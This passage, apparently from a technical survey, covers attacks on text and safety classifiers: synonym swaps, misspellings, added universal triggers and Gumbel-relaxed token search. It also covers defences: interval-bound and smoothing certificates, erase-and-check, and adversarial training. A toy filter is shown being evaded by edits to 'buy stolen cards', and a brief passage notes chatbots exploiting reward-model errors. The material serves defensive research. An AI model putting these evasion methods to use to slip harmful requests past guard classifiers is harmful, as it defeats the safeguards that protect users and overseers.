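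The permitted edits affected success more than the search method did. With the same reviews, classifier and greedy search, success ranged from 39.5% to 93.2% depending on where the substitutes came from and how strictly the tester filtered them. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* found that TextFooler had reported higher success than the genetic attack because its constraints were looser. When both searches used TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of short film reviews and TextFooler's search on 91.1%, although TextFooler's used about one-fortieth as many queries.

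### Misspellings, additions and paraphrases

Swapping characters can defeat a classifier with fewer changes than swapping words. In *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) reduced a character-based classifier's accuracy to chance by changing five characters. A misspelling can also turn a word in a classifier's vocabulary into one outside it. If the toy classifier gives every unknown word the embedding (0, 0), a single edit that misspells *stolen* lowers the score from 0.45 to −1.05, and a person can still read the message.

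Classifiers that read characters have no fixed list of words, but they are fragile for a related reason. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that changing one letter often moved a word's internal representation close to those of unrelated words. Adding an exclamation mark inside *past*, for example, made *pasturing* its nearest neighbour. They allowed a letter change only when the result was not a word in the vocabulary, so their attack could not turn *now* into *not*. This rule seems to have preserved the meaning well, since crowdworkers who sorted the articles by topic had a median accuracy of 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered versions.

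An attacker can also add words to a message instead of changing the ones already there. Suppose *please* has the embedding (−0.3, 0.1) in the toy classifier. Adding it lowers the score by 0.5, so "buy stolen cards please" scores −0.05 and passes. Because this classifier adds up its embeddings, the same word lowers every message's score by the same amount. Real networks are more complex, but attackers have found short strings, called universal triggers, that cause errors on many different inputs. An attacker finds a trigger by optimising one string over a collection of texts, and can then add it to later messages without repeating the search. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020), triggers found with white-box access to one model can also work on others. Adding text keeps the original request intact, although it can change how a policy applies to that request.

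Paraphrasing changes the most text at once, because a translation system or language model rewords the whole text. The attacker generates several paraphrases and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst. Paraphrases can differ from the original in word order and sentence structure, which synonym swaps can't change. The simplest version of this search uses one classifier query per paraphrase and no gradient, but it only tests texts that the rewording model happens to write.

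### Optimising a mixture of tokens

Choosing edits one at a time ignores how they interact. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) optimises all positions at once by giving each position a probability for every token in the vocabulary. At each position, the classifier receives the average of the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. This average changes smoothly with the probabilities, so ordinary gradient descent can optimise them.

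The probabilities come from a table of adjustable numbers Θ, with one row for each position i and one column for each token j. At each step the attack adds random noise G to the table and computes

$$\tilde{\pi}_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij} + G_{ij})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{v} \exp\big((\Theta_{iv} + G_{iv})/\tau\big)}$$

The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, chosen so that the token with the largest noisy value is a correct random draw from the underlying probabilities. A low temperature τ puts nearly all of each mixture's weight on one token, so the mixture resembles real text, while a higher temperature gives smoother gradients.

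Guo and colleagues then adjust Θ to minimise a sum of three terms. The first measures how much higher the classifier scores the correct label than any other, and drops to zero once the classifier mislabels the mixture by a chosen margin. The second penalises text to which a language model assigns low probability. The third penalises text whose meaning seems to differ from the original, measured by comparing the representations of the tokens in context. The last two terms are penalties rather than strict limits, so the attack can still change the meaning if doing so lowers the first term enough.

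The final step is to draw real tokens from the probabilities and run the classifier on each resulting message, because a mixture is not itself a message. Suppose optimisation gives each of the three toy substitutes a probability of 0.8. The average embeddings score 0.45 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.03, so the mixture passes. A message drawn from it passes only if it contains both *taken* and *plastic*, which happens 64% of the time. With five draws, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%.

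On a news dataset, this attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%, compared with 10.6% after BERT-Attack. Its altered texts were also closer to the originals, though only according to an automatic similarity score. The attacker can also keep drawing new texts and trying them on a different classifier that returns only its decision. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) applies the same relaxation to parts of words, with penalties that keep changes in length and appearance small.

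### Comparing edits with an embedding radius

The toy message is small enough to list all seven altered versions and measure how far each one lies from the original in embedding space:

| Message | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| buy stolen plastic | 0.100 | 0.25 |
| buy taken cards | 0.141 | 0.15 |
| get stolen cards | 0.141 | 0.35 |
| buy taken plastic | 0.173 | −0.05 |
| get stolen plastic | 0.173 | 0.15 |
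| get taken cards | 0.200 | 0.05 |
| get taken plastic | 0.224 | −0.15 |

The embedding test and the edit test each cover inputs that the other misses. At ε = 0.10, the classifier passes the embedding test because no perturbation of the embeddings within that radius can flip its decision. Two swaps still get the message past it, because they move the embeddings by 0.173, which is more than the embedding test allows. At ε = 0.15, the classifier fails the embedding test, even though it correctly flags all three of the permitted messages within that radius.

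*SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024) argues that the first kind of mismatch is common in practice. Word substitutions often move a text further than the ε used in embedding-based training, into regions where the training never tested the model. No value of ε covers a message with an added word.

### Whether the altered text keeps its label

A reader who hadn't seen the original text might not recognise "buy taken plastic" as a request for stolen payment cards. If a moderator wouldn't recognise it either, the classifier was right to let it pass, and the search did not find an error. Most published success rates for word swaps are open to the same doubt.

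*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* tested whether the edits made by TextFooler and the genetic attack preserved meaning. For each attack and dataset, the researchers took 100 altered texts that had fooled a classifier and showed each one beside its original, with the differences highlighted. Ten crowdworkers per text rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both well below the 4 that the researchers required. One edit changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than their originals.

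The researchers then tightened TextFooler's constraints. They used further ratings to find how similar two words, and two sentences, had to be before people agreed on average that the meaning was the same, and they rejected any edit that added a grammatical error. Success collapsed:

| Texts | Meaning rating, original constraints | Meaning rating, strict | Success, original constraints | Success, strict |
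|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The meaning constraints caused most of the fall in success. On the short reviews, dropping the grammar check raised success only from 10.6% to 11.6%, while dropping the limit on word similarity raised it to 52.9%. The genetic method, a stronger search, still reached only 12.0% under the strict constraints. Ebrahimi and colleagues also had little success with word swaps when they required similar embeddings and the same part of speech. One or two swaps then fooled a sentiment classifier on only 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), another evaluation, found that most attacks often produced unnatural language and failed to preserve the label properly.

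Jin and colleagues had reported much better results for TextFooler. Their judges rated the similarity between altered and original short film reviews at 0.91 out of 1, and the labels people assigned to the two versions agreed 92% of the time. The similarity score is probably high partly because the judges were asked only whether the sentences were similar. The agreement on labels is harder to dismiss, because a text can lose some of its meaning and keep its label. But agreement depends on the task: it was 85% for pairs of sentences that people had to check for consistency, and in a similar task Li and colleagues found that human accuracy fell from 90% on the originals to 70% after BERT-Attack.

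Neither set of success rates in the table therefore measures robust error. The high rates include many edits that people didn't accept, and the low ones leave out acceptable edits that fell below the similarity thresholds, as well as every attack other than synonym swaps. A safety classifier also needs different constraints on edits from a film-review classifier. An attacker can use bad grammar if the readers will tolerate it. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* gives the example of people who download an illegally shared file knowing that someone has altered it, and who don't mind as long as they can follow the content. The edits have to preserve whatever made the text disallowed, and on that measure the results may be better than for reviews, as they were for the abusive comments that Asthana and colleagues checked.

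Language models probably judge meaning better than the sentence encoders used in these studies, but a good judge doesn't solve the problem if the search selects texts that the judge wrongly approves. Suppose a judge approves 910 altered texts, of which 900 have kept their label and 10 have not, so about 99% of its approvals are correct. The classifier mislabels 1% of the 900, which makes nine real failures. If it also gives nine of the other ten their correct new label, the test records those as failures too, because it still expects the original label. Half of the 18 recorded failures are then false.

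The judge can also wrongly reject a genuine failure. If the guard model and the judge are similar language models, an edit that hides the harmful meaning from one may hide it from the other. A tester can estimate both errors by having people label, under the policy in question, a sample of the texts that fooled the classifier and a sample of those the judge rejected. The judge's accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs can't replace this check, because those pairs weren't found by searching for texts that models misread.

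## Proving that no allowed edit changes the decision

Human review can remove false failures from a test, but it can't reveal failures that the search missed. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, measured how many a search can miss. They trained a small network to judge the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, partly on sentences altered by HotFlip. They allowed up to three typos per sentence, each replacing a character with a neighbour on the keyboard. When HotFlip chose the typos, the classifier's accuracy was 74.9%. When the researchers ran it on every permitted version, up to 1.4 million for a single sentence, it classified every version correctly for only 25.8% of sentences. When the allowed edits were synonyms instead of typos, the gap was much smaller, 76.8% against 74.6%, probably because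 no sentence had more than 5,136 versions.

An attack can miss versions of a text that the classifier gets wrong, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy, which is 100% minus the robust error. A certificate is a proof that no member of S(x) changes the decision. Certified accuracy, the share of texts with both a correct decision and a certificate, is a lower limit on robust accuracy. Running the classifier on every version would give the exact robust accuracy, but the median film review had 10³¹ versions under the synonym lists used in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019).

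### Boxes around words

Both teams used interval bound propagation, which computes a range for every number in the network instead of a single value. Jia and colleagues start by drawing a box around the embeddings of each word and its permitted substitutes. In the toy classifier, with one substitute per word, the boxes are:

| Word or substitute | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| *buy*, *get* | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
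| *stolen*, *taken* | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| *cards*, *plastic* | 0.0 to 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

The next step is to find the lowest score these ranges allow. If a layer multiplies its inputs by weights a and adds a constant b, and input j lies between l_j and u_j, the lowest possible output is

$$z_{\min} = \sum_j \min(a_j l_j,\; a_j u_j) + b$$

Both toy weights are positive, so the lowest score uses the lower end of each range: 2 × 0.6 + 0.5 − 1.95 = −0.25. This is below zero, so there is no certificate. It is also lower than −0.15, the score of the worst real message, "get taken plastic", because the box for *buy* and *get* includes the corner (0.1, 0.1), which matches neither word.

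This box lets every word change at once, so it overestimates what an attacker limited to one swap can do. With one swap, the three possible messages score 0.35, 0.15 and 0.25. The lowest score is 0.15, so the decision to flag "buy stolen cards" is certified against any single listed swap. With two swaps, the lowest score is 0.45 − 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.05, and no certificate is possible because "buy taken plastic" passes.

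Adding up the largest drops works only because the toy score is linear. For a real network and up to δ edits, Huang and colleagues take each message that is one edit away from the original, move its embeddings δ times as far from the original, and bound the score over the region enclosed by these points and the original. The region contains every message with up to δ edits, but also points that don't correspond to any message. On the toy classifier with δ = 2, it includes a point where the drop from replacing *stolen* counts twice, which gives a bound of −0.15 instead of −0.05. If every score were 0.10 higher, the classifier would withstand all pairs of swaps but the bound would still be negative, so a missing certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists.

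In a deeper network, the tester passes the ranges through one layer after another. A function that only increases maps the ends of one range to the ends of the next. When two numbers are multiplied, the smallest and largest possible results are among the four products of their ranges' ends. Jia and colleagues combined such rules to cover attention, the operation that lets a model weigh tokens against each other. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. Their method certified 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

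The ranges become looser with depth because the method treats each number as if it could vary independently. If two units in a layer always have the same value, somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.3 to 0.3. The next layer starts with this overly wide range and adds more error of the same kind.

Training can keep the ranges narrow. Jia and colleagues trained networks to minimise a mixture of the ordinary loss and the upper bound on the worst-case loss. These are the results for one small network on film reviews:

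| Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly altered reviews added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Minimising the bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The two limits in the last row are close enough to give the network's robust accuracy on these reviews to within a percentage point. Achieving this lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

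A simpler way to guarantee that swapping synonyms never changes the decision would be to give all synonyms the same embedding. Jia and colleagues found that this would destroy too much information, because chains of near-synonyms linked 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into a single group, which included both "good" and "bad".

These results come from shallow networks. When *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) applied interval bounds to BERT, the bounds were too loose to give any result. Most current guard models are far larger than BERT.

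### Votes over random substitutions

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids this problem by treating the classifier as a black box. Its method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of a text, replacing each word with a random draw from a set of up to 100 related words. It then runs the classifier on every copy and takes the most common verdict.

The proof depends on how much these sets overlap. Suppose the sets for *stolen* and *taken* have 100 words each and share 98 of them. Random copies of "buy stolen cards" and "buy taken cards" then come from the same pool 98% of the time. Whatever the classifier does with the other 2%, the swap can change a verdict's share of the vote by at most two percentage points. If the attacker swaps several words, the overlaps multiply, and the largest possible change is

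$$q = 1 - \prod_i q_i$$

where q_i is the smallest overlap between the set for word i and the set for any of its permitted substitutes. An attack could take q from the winning verdict and give q to the runner-up, so the certificate requires a lead of more than 2q. With three words at 98% overlap, q is about 0.06, and a vote of 90% to 10% is easily enough. With 35 such words, q exceeds one half and even a unanimous vote earns no certificate. Long reviews can still earn one, because small groups of synonyms share a single set. Swapping words within such a group doesn't affect the vote at all.

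Nobody can run the classifier on every possible copy, so Ye and colleagues estimated each vote from 5,000 copies. To keep the chance of a wrong certificate at or below 1%, they subtracted a margin (about 0.046 with two labels) from the lead. The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original classifier, so an operator who wants its protection has to run the classifier many times on every message.

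Larger sets overlap more but obscure the text's meaning. With sets of up to 20 words, a small network had 88.5% accuracy on unaltered film reviews and 65.6% certified accuracy. With a limit of 1,000 words, these fell to 67.5% and 65.1%. Certified accuracy was highest with a limit of 100 words, as the table shows.

| Source | Classifier and permitted edits | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Certified accuracy |
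|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Small network, synonyms | 81% | 74.2% |
| Huang and colleagues | Small network, up to 3 synonyms | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | Small network, up to 3 typos | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Ye and colleagues | Small network, synonyms | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| Ye and colleagues | BERT, synonyms | not reported | 87.4% |

All five classifiers judged film reviews, and Huang and colleagues' figures in the last column come from running every permitted version. The rows can't be ranked against each other because the texts and synonym lists differ. With Ye and colleagues' lists, Jia and colleagues' method certified 79.7% of reviews instead of 74.2%. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports 76.45% on film reviews for its own smoothing method, about seven points above the runner-up. That lead is inconsistent with the 87.4%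 for BERT unless the conditions differed. Results also depend heavily on the task. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, Ye and colleagues certified only 24.9%.

### Erasing added text

None of these certificates covers added words, which are a common way to get a disallowed request past a filter. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for this case called erase-and-check. It deletes the last token of a message, then the last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens, and runs a safety classifier on the full message and every shortened version. If the classifier flags any of them, the method flags the message.

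The toy message "buy stolen cards please" scores −0.05 and passes the classifier. Erase-and-check deletes *please* and flags the full message because the remaining text, "buy stolen cards", scores 0.45. It will flag "buy stolen cards" followed by any ending of up to d tokens, because one of the shortened versions it checks is always the original message. The proof doesn't require bounds on the classifier's internals.

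Certified accuracy on disallowed messages is therefore at least the classifier's accuracy on the same messages without additions. Kumar and colleagues measured that accuracy at 92% for Llama 2, a language model they prompted to act as a classifier, and 100% for DistilBERT, a small encoder they trained for the task. The DistilBERT result comes from only 120 prompts, so its true miss rate could plausibly be 2%. Without erasure, a gradient-based attack that added 20 tokens got every disallowed prompt past DistilBERT.

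The guarantee applies to new requests only if the classifier recognises them in their unedited form. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that the accuracy of the best of ten guard models fell from 91.0% on public test prompts to 33.8% on unseen ones.

The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 20-token message and d = 6, the method has to check this many shortened versions:

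| Where the attacker adds tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 6 |
| In one block anywhere | 105 |
| Scattered anywhere | 60,459 |

For a 200-token message, protecting against six tokens added at the end requires checking 6 shortened versions, but protecting against six tokens scattered anywhere requires checking more than 80 billion. Even short prompts took DistilBERT an average of 28 seconds each when protecting against six scattered tokens. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the versions with tokens erased from the end. This caught over 90% of the attacks they ran, but it carries no guarantee.

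Every extra check is another chance to flag an allowed message by mistake. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of versions, independently of one another, 106 checks would flag about 10% of allowed messages. The measured effect was much smaller. DistilBERT passed 98.3% of safe prompts when the method erased blocks of up to 30 tokens, probably because its training had included shortened safe prompts. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy fell faster. But DistilBERT's result came from only 120 prompts, two of which it wrongly flagged. That sample is far too small to show whether the method could meet a target like the 0.1% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues set. The safe prompts were also easy, such as questions about solar energy and Marie Curie.

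Some false positives are unavoidable. "Never send me your password" is good advice, but deleting its first word leaves a request that the forum forbids. If erase-and-check allows for text added at the start, it will flag the advice whenever the classifier correctly flags the request. This happens because the guarantee covers every insertion in the perturbation set, including those that change the correct label.

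### Certifying only the last layer

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) certified guard models without passing bounds through the encoder. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through three classifiers they had trained, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, and drew boxes around the resulting representations. They computed the lowest score the head could give inside each box, using the same formula as interval bound propagation. If that score was above the threshold, the head would flag every point in the box.

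All three classifiers failed this test, but some of the 10,000 texts already scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. A box can't be certified if it contains a text the classifier misses, so the failures reflect ordinary errors at least as much as hidden weaknesses.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the representations and calculated that the head would flag 90% of the distribution for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its figure to 100%, but the head then also flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts. These percentages describe a fitted distribution and don't rule out any particular attack. Neither method shows which edits to a text would move its representation into or out of the region, because that depends on the encoder.

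### Edits outside the list

A certificate covers only the edits in its perturbation set. The toy message has a certificate against any single listed swap, but misspelling *stolen* or adding *please* still gets it past the classifier. Erase-and-check catches *please* but misses "buy taken plastic", because every shortened version of that message also scores below zero. One way to combine the two kinds of proof is to check each shortened version with a classifier certified against swaps. With 5,000 votes per version and endings of up to 20 tokens, this would take 105,000 classifier runs per message.

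Rewording is harder to guarantee against. Huang and colleagues exclude paraphrases and texts translated into another language and back from their guarantee. Ye and colleagues leave words outside their lists to future work, and Kumar and colleagues' guarantee no longer holds if the attacker changes the original request at all. Translating a request into another language or presenting it as a scene in a novel may change nearly every token, and nobody has a complete list of such versions from which to build a box or a vote. Ordinary testing has done little to fill this gap. Pinneri and Louizos note that researchers working on guard models have traditionally paid less attention to whether verdicts stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.

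A list of allowed substitutes can also be too broad. Jia and colleagues based theirs on the substitutes used by the genetic attack, but readers gave that attack's altered texts low scores for preserving meaning. They tightened the rules to limit drift in meaning. If some substitutes still change the correct label, though, training for a certificate teaches the classifier to ignore differences that should change its decision.

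Defenders of certificates reply that a narrow guarantee is still useful. Jia and colleagues call robustness to word swaps "necessary (but not sufficient)" for understanding language. Kumar and colleagues point out that the main automated attacks on chatbots at the time added text at the end of a prompt or in one block. They add that their guarantee also holds against any future algorithm that does the same within the length limit. Such a guarantee matters because people can copy a universal trigger without any skill.

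The argument is strongest for text added at the end, where protecting against one more token requires only one more check. It is weaker for synonyms, because an attacker blocked from swapping words can ask a language model for a paraphrase, which also takes little effort.

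## Training the classifier on perturbed inputs

A developer who finds an altered text that fools a classifier can label the text correctly, add it to the training data and train again. Adversarial training makes this search part of every training step, so the classifier continually trains on inputs chosen to make it fail. This method gives no guarantees about the finished classifier, but it works on large networks and can use any alteration a developer can generate, including the paraphrases that no certificate covers.

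### The objective and one training step

Adversarial training looks for the parameters θ that make the worst-case loss as small as possible on average:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} \ell(f_\theta(x'),\, y)\Big]$$

The attacker's problem is the maximum and the developer's is the minimum. Nobody can solve either exactly for a neural network, so training alternates between them. At each step, the developer takes a small batch of labelled texts and searches for a damaging version x′ of each one, holding the parameters fixed. The developer then holds x′ fixed and updates the parameters to reduce

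$$\ell(f_\theta(x),\, y) + \lambda\, \ell(f_\theta(x'),\, y)$$

The first term is the clean loss, which keeps the classifier accurate on unaltered texts, and λ sets the weight of the perturbed loss. Each update changes the classifier's weaknesses, so the next step needs a new search for perturbations.

The toy message "buy stolen cards" scores 0.45, and the worst embedding perturbation of length 0.15 lowers its score to −0.13. The clean loss is 0.49 and the perturbed loss is 0.76. With λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, one update of the final layer changes its weights from (2, 1) to about (2.07, 1.05) and its constant from −1.95 to −1.86. The message now scores 0.64, and the worst perturbation of the same length lowers its score to 0.03, so the classifier flags it with or without the perturbation.

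The update raises the scores of other messages too. "Buy taken plastic" used to pass with a score of −0.05, and the classifier now flags it with a score of 0.12. But suppose *gift* has the embedding (0.4, 0.2). The embeddings of "buy gift cards" then add up to (0.7, 0.5), the same sum as for "buy taken plastic", so the classifier now flags this harmless message too. Adding allowed messages to the training data can't fix this if training changes only the weights, because two messages with the same representation get the same score whatever the weights are. Training has to change the embeddings or the encoder.

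### Perturbed embeddings

Miyato and colleagues added the loss on perturbed embeddings to the ordinary loss. Their label-free version instead added the divergence between the predictions before and after the perturbation, so they could train on 50,000 unlabelled film reviews as well as 25,000 labelled ones. Test error on unaltered reviews fell from 7.39% to 5.91%. Random noise helped less than any of the worst-case methods. *Bad* was still among the ten nearest neighbours of *good* after training with noise, but not after training with worst-case perturbations.

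Searching with several gradient steps is expensive. Finding a perturbation in K steps takes K forward and backward passes, while an ordinary update takes one. *FreeLB* makes better use of these passes. A backward pass that computes the gradient for the embeddings can also compute the gradient for the parameters at almost no extra cost. FreeLB starts from a small random perturbation r₀, saves the parameter gradient at each step of the search, and makes one update using the average:

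$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(s + r_t),\, y)$$

The classifier therefore trains on K perturbed versions of each text instead of only the last. This raised the average score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tests, from 78.3 to 79.4 for a small BERT model and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa, a larger model.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, kept the ordinary loss and added a penalty for any change in the predicted probabilities:

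$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}(p_s \,\|\, p_{s+r}) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{s+r} \,\|\, p_s)\Big]$$

Here p_s and p_{s+r} are the predictions before and after the perturbation. This penalty resembles the label-free loss but measures the divergence in both directions. A second penalty keeps the model's predictions close to those of a running average of its earlier versions, so that no single update changes the model too much. With both penalties, BERT's accuracy on a small test of whether one sentence follows from another rose from 63.5% to 71.2%. Its accuracy on film-review sentences rose only from 92.9% to 93.0%.

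These gains surprised researchers, because adversarial training usually makes image classifiers worse on unaltered images. *FreeLB* cites drops of up to 10% on one standard image collection and 15% on another. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gains on text to reduced overfitting, since a very large pretrained model can memorise a small set of labelled texts, and penalising sudden changes in its output makes this harder. Their results mostly fit this explanation. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on a paraphrase task with 3,700 training texts, but by only 0.6 on one with 364,000.

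The choice of ε probably matters as well. Miyato and colleagues picked the value that gave the best accuracy on held-out reviews. In SMART, each number in an embedding could change by at most 0.00001. A perturbation that small smooths the classifier around each training text, but does little to prepare it for an attacker who replaces a word.

*FreeLB* calls an attacker who perturbs embeddings "strictly stronger" than one who edits text, because embeddings can move to points that no text reaches. This is true only if the permitted perturbations also include the text attacker's edits, and word swaps often move embeddings further than the permitted perturbations do. Raina and colleagues measured a small improvement against character edits, which suggests that a little protection carries over to real text.

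Qiu, Zhang and Zhou (2021), in *Improving Gradient-based Adversarial Training for Text Classification by Contrastive Learning and Auto-Encoder*, offer another reason for the weak protection. Training can reduce the loss on perturbed embeddings by adjusting the final classifier, while perturbations still shift the encoder's representation almost as much as before. One of their methods adds a loss that pulls the original and perturbed representations of a text together and pushes both away from texts with other labels. The other trains the model to reconstruct the original words from the perturbed representation.

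### Generated edits and rewrites

Training on altered texts avoids the mismatch between embedding perturbations and real edits. The developer runs an attack such as TextFooler on the classifier and trains on the texts it produces. This takes more compute, because the attack queries the classifier many times for each text. Training on random edits takes less but also protects less. In Jia and colleagues' tests, it gave less than half the accuracy under attack that training for a certificate did.

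Formento and colleagues examined how the encoder represents texts altered by such edits. With two sentiment labels, they expected two clusters of texts, but word-swap attacks produced four because the altered texts formed their own clusters. The final classifier had learned its boundary from the original clusters, so it did badly on the new ones. To address this, the researchers used existing attacks to generate word swaps during training and added a penalty on the distance between the altered and original groups. This brought the altered and original clusters together and made the two labels almost separable by a straight line.

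Training on perturbed inputs teaches the classifier a mistake if an edit changes the correct label but the example keeps the old one. For example, if "buy used cards" keeps the label "disallowed" from the original message, the classifier learns to flag people who trade second-hand cards. In a test, the same wrong label would cause a false failure and distort only the score.

### People looking for failures

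People can invent indirect insults and scenarios that a word-swapping program would never produce, and they can check the label as they write. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a classifier would accept as safe. They retrained the classifier on the successful messages, had the workers attack the new version, and repeated the cycle. The workers soon relied less on swear words and more on figurative language and negation. The retrained classifiers were much better at detecting such messages than classifiers trained only on ordinary comments.

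In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to train a classifier that would almost never fail to reject story continuations in which someone gets injured. Contractors searched for failures by hand and with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. Adversarial training roughly doubled the average time they needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it, but one person could still break the classifier in under an hour. The training did not affect performance on ordinary stories.

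### Whether protection carries over to other attacks

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tests how well training against one kind of attack protects against others. It covers retrievers, which find passages that match a search query, rerankers, which put those passages in order, and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. None of these is a safety classifier, but like a safety classifier, each gives a text a score that someone may want to manipulate.

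For the reward models, they used 100 prompts, each with one good answer and three bad ones, and attacked the bad answers. An attack succeeded if the edited bad answer outscored the good one. They tried small random changes to characters and words, HotFlip's gradient-guided swaps, and swaps suggested by a language model. In a separate test, they inserted an unrelated sentence into the good answer and counted any increase in its score as a failure.

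The edit attacks used beam search for up to 512 steps. Each step kept 16 versions of the text and made 16 variants of each, which gave 256 candidates. An attack that ran for all 512 steps therefore tried about 131,000 candidates.

In training, Tamber and colleagues made a single edit to each text and penalised the model if its score s went up:

$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\big)^2$$

They also trained on one-step embedding perturbations, and on paraphrases that should score the same as the original. For each method, they chose the strength that gave the lowest loss on unaltered validation texts. The combined method used everything except paraphrases. These are the attack success rates for a reward model with 3 billion parameters:

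| Training | Random edits | HotFlip | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Random edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| HotFlip | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Embedding perturbations | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
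| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

HotFlip training also raised the average number of steps a HotFlip attack needed from 93.8 to 258. Part of this increase comes from counting each failed attack as 512 steps. With only successful attacks counted, the average would still roughly double, from about 73 steps before training to 140 after.

Training on HotFlip edits helped against random edits almost as much as training on random edits did, but no method helped much against language-model swaps. Those swaps produce the most readable text and don't require access to the classifier's weights. Much stronger HotFlip training cut HotFlip's success rate to 42.0%, but language-model swaps still succeeded 89.7% of the time.

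Protection carried over even less between edits and insertions. For the rerankers, training on inserted sentences cut the success rate of insertions from 21.1% to 0.20%, but HotFlip's rose from 97.9% to 100%. Training on random edits raised the success rate of insertions from 21.1% to 23.0%. A developer who tests only against the attack used in training would miss these increases.

Tamber and colleagues also warn that a small attack budget can make a model look robust. They attacked a retriever with random edits, before and after strong training on the same kind of edit:

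| Search | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 beams, 8 variants each, 128 steps | 72.16% | 9.28% |
| 16 beams, 16 variants each, 512 steps | 99.66% | 78.01% |

The larger search can try 16 times as many candidates as the smaller one. Training seems to stop most attacks that use the smaller search, but much of the benefit comes from delaying attacks beyond the test's limit. That delay still helps if an operator limits how often a user can try.

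Adversarial training did little harm to these models' ordinary performance. The reward model's average accuracy on two benchmarks was 63.3% without adversarial training and 62.9% with the combined method. The retriever's loss on unaltered texts fell from 0.879 to 0.860 with moderate embedding perturbations but rose to 0.883 with the strongest ones, which suggests that accuracy gains depend on keeping ε small.

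A chatbot trained to maximise a reward model's score will learn to exploit that model's mistakes, so it acts as an attacker even though nobody designed it as one. Tamber and colleagues trained one chatbot with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model and another with a version that had gone through combined training. A separate language model rated the second chatbot's answers better in 46.3% of comparisons, the first's better in 42.6%, and the rest as ties. The difference is small but statistically significant.

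The percentages don't apply to safety classifiers, mainly because a successful attack is defined differently. Tamber and colleagues didn't need to check whether the edits preserved meaning, because a bad answer garbled by hundreds of edits is still worse than the good answer, but a disallowed message garbled as heavily may no longer break the policy. The finding about transfer is more likely to hold, because many guard models are language models fine-tuned similarly. Using a larger model is not a reliable alternative to training either. Among three ready-made reward models of the same family, HotFlip succeeded on 88.0% of texts against the 8-billion-parameter model and 68.3% against the 3-billion-parameter one.

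### Equal verdicts on paraphrases

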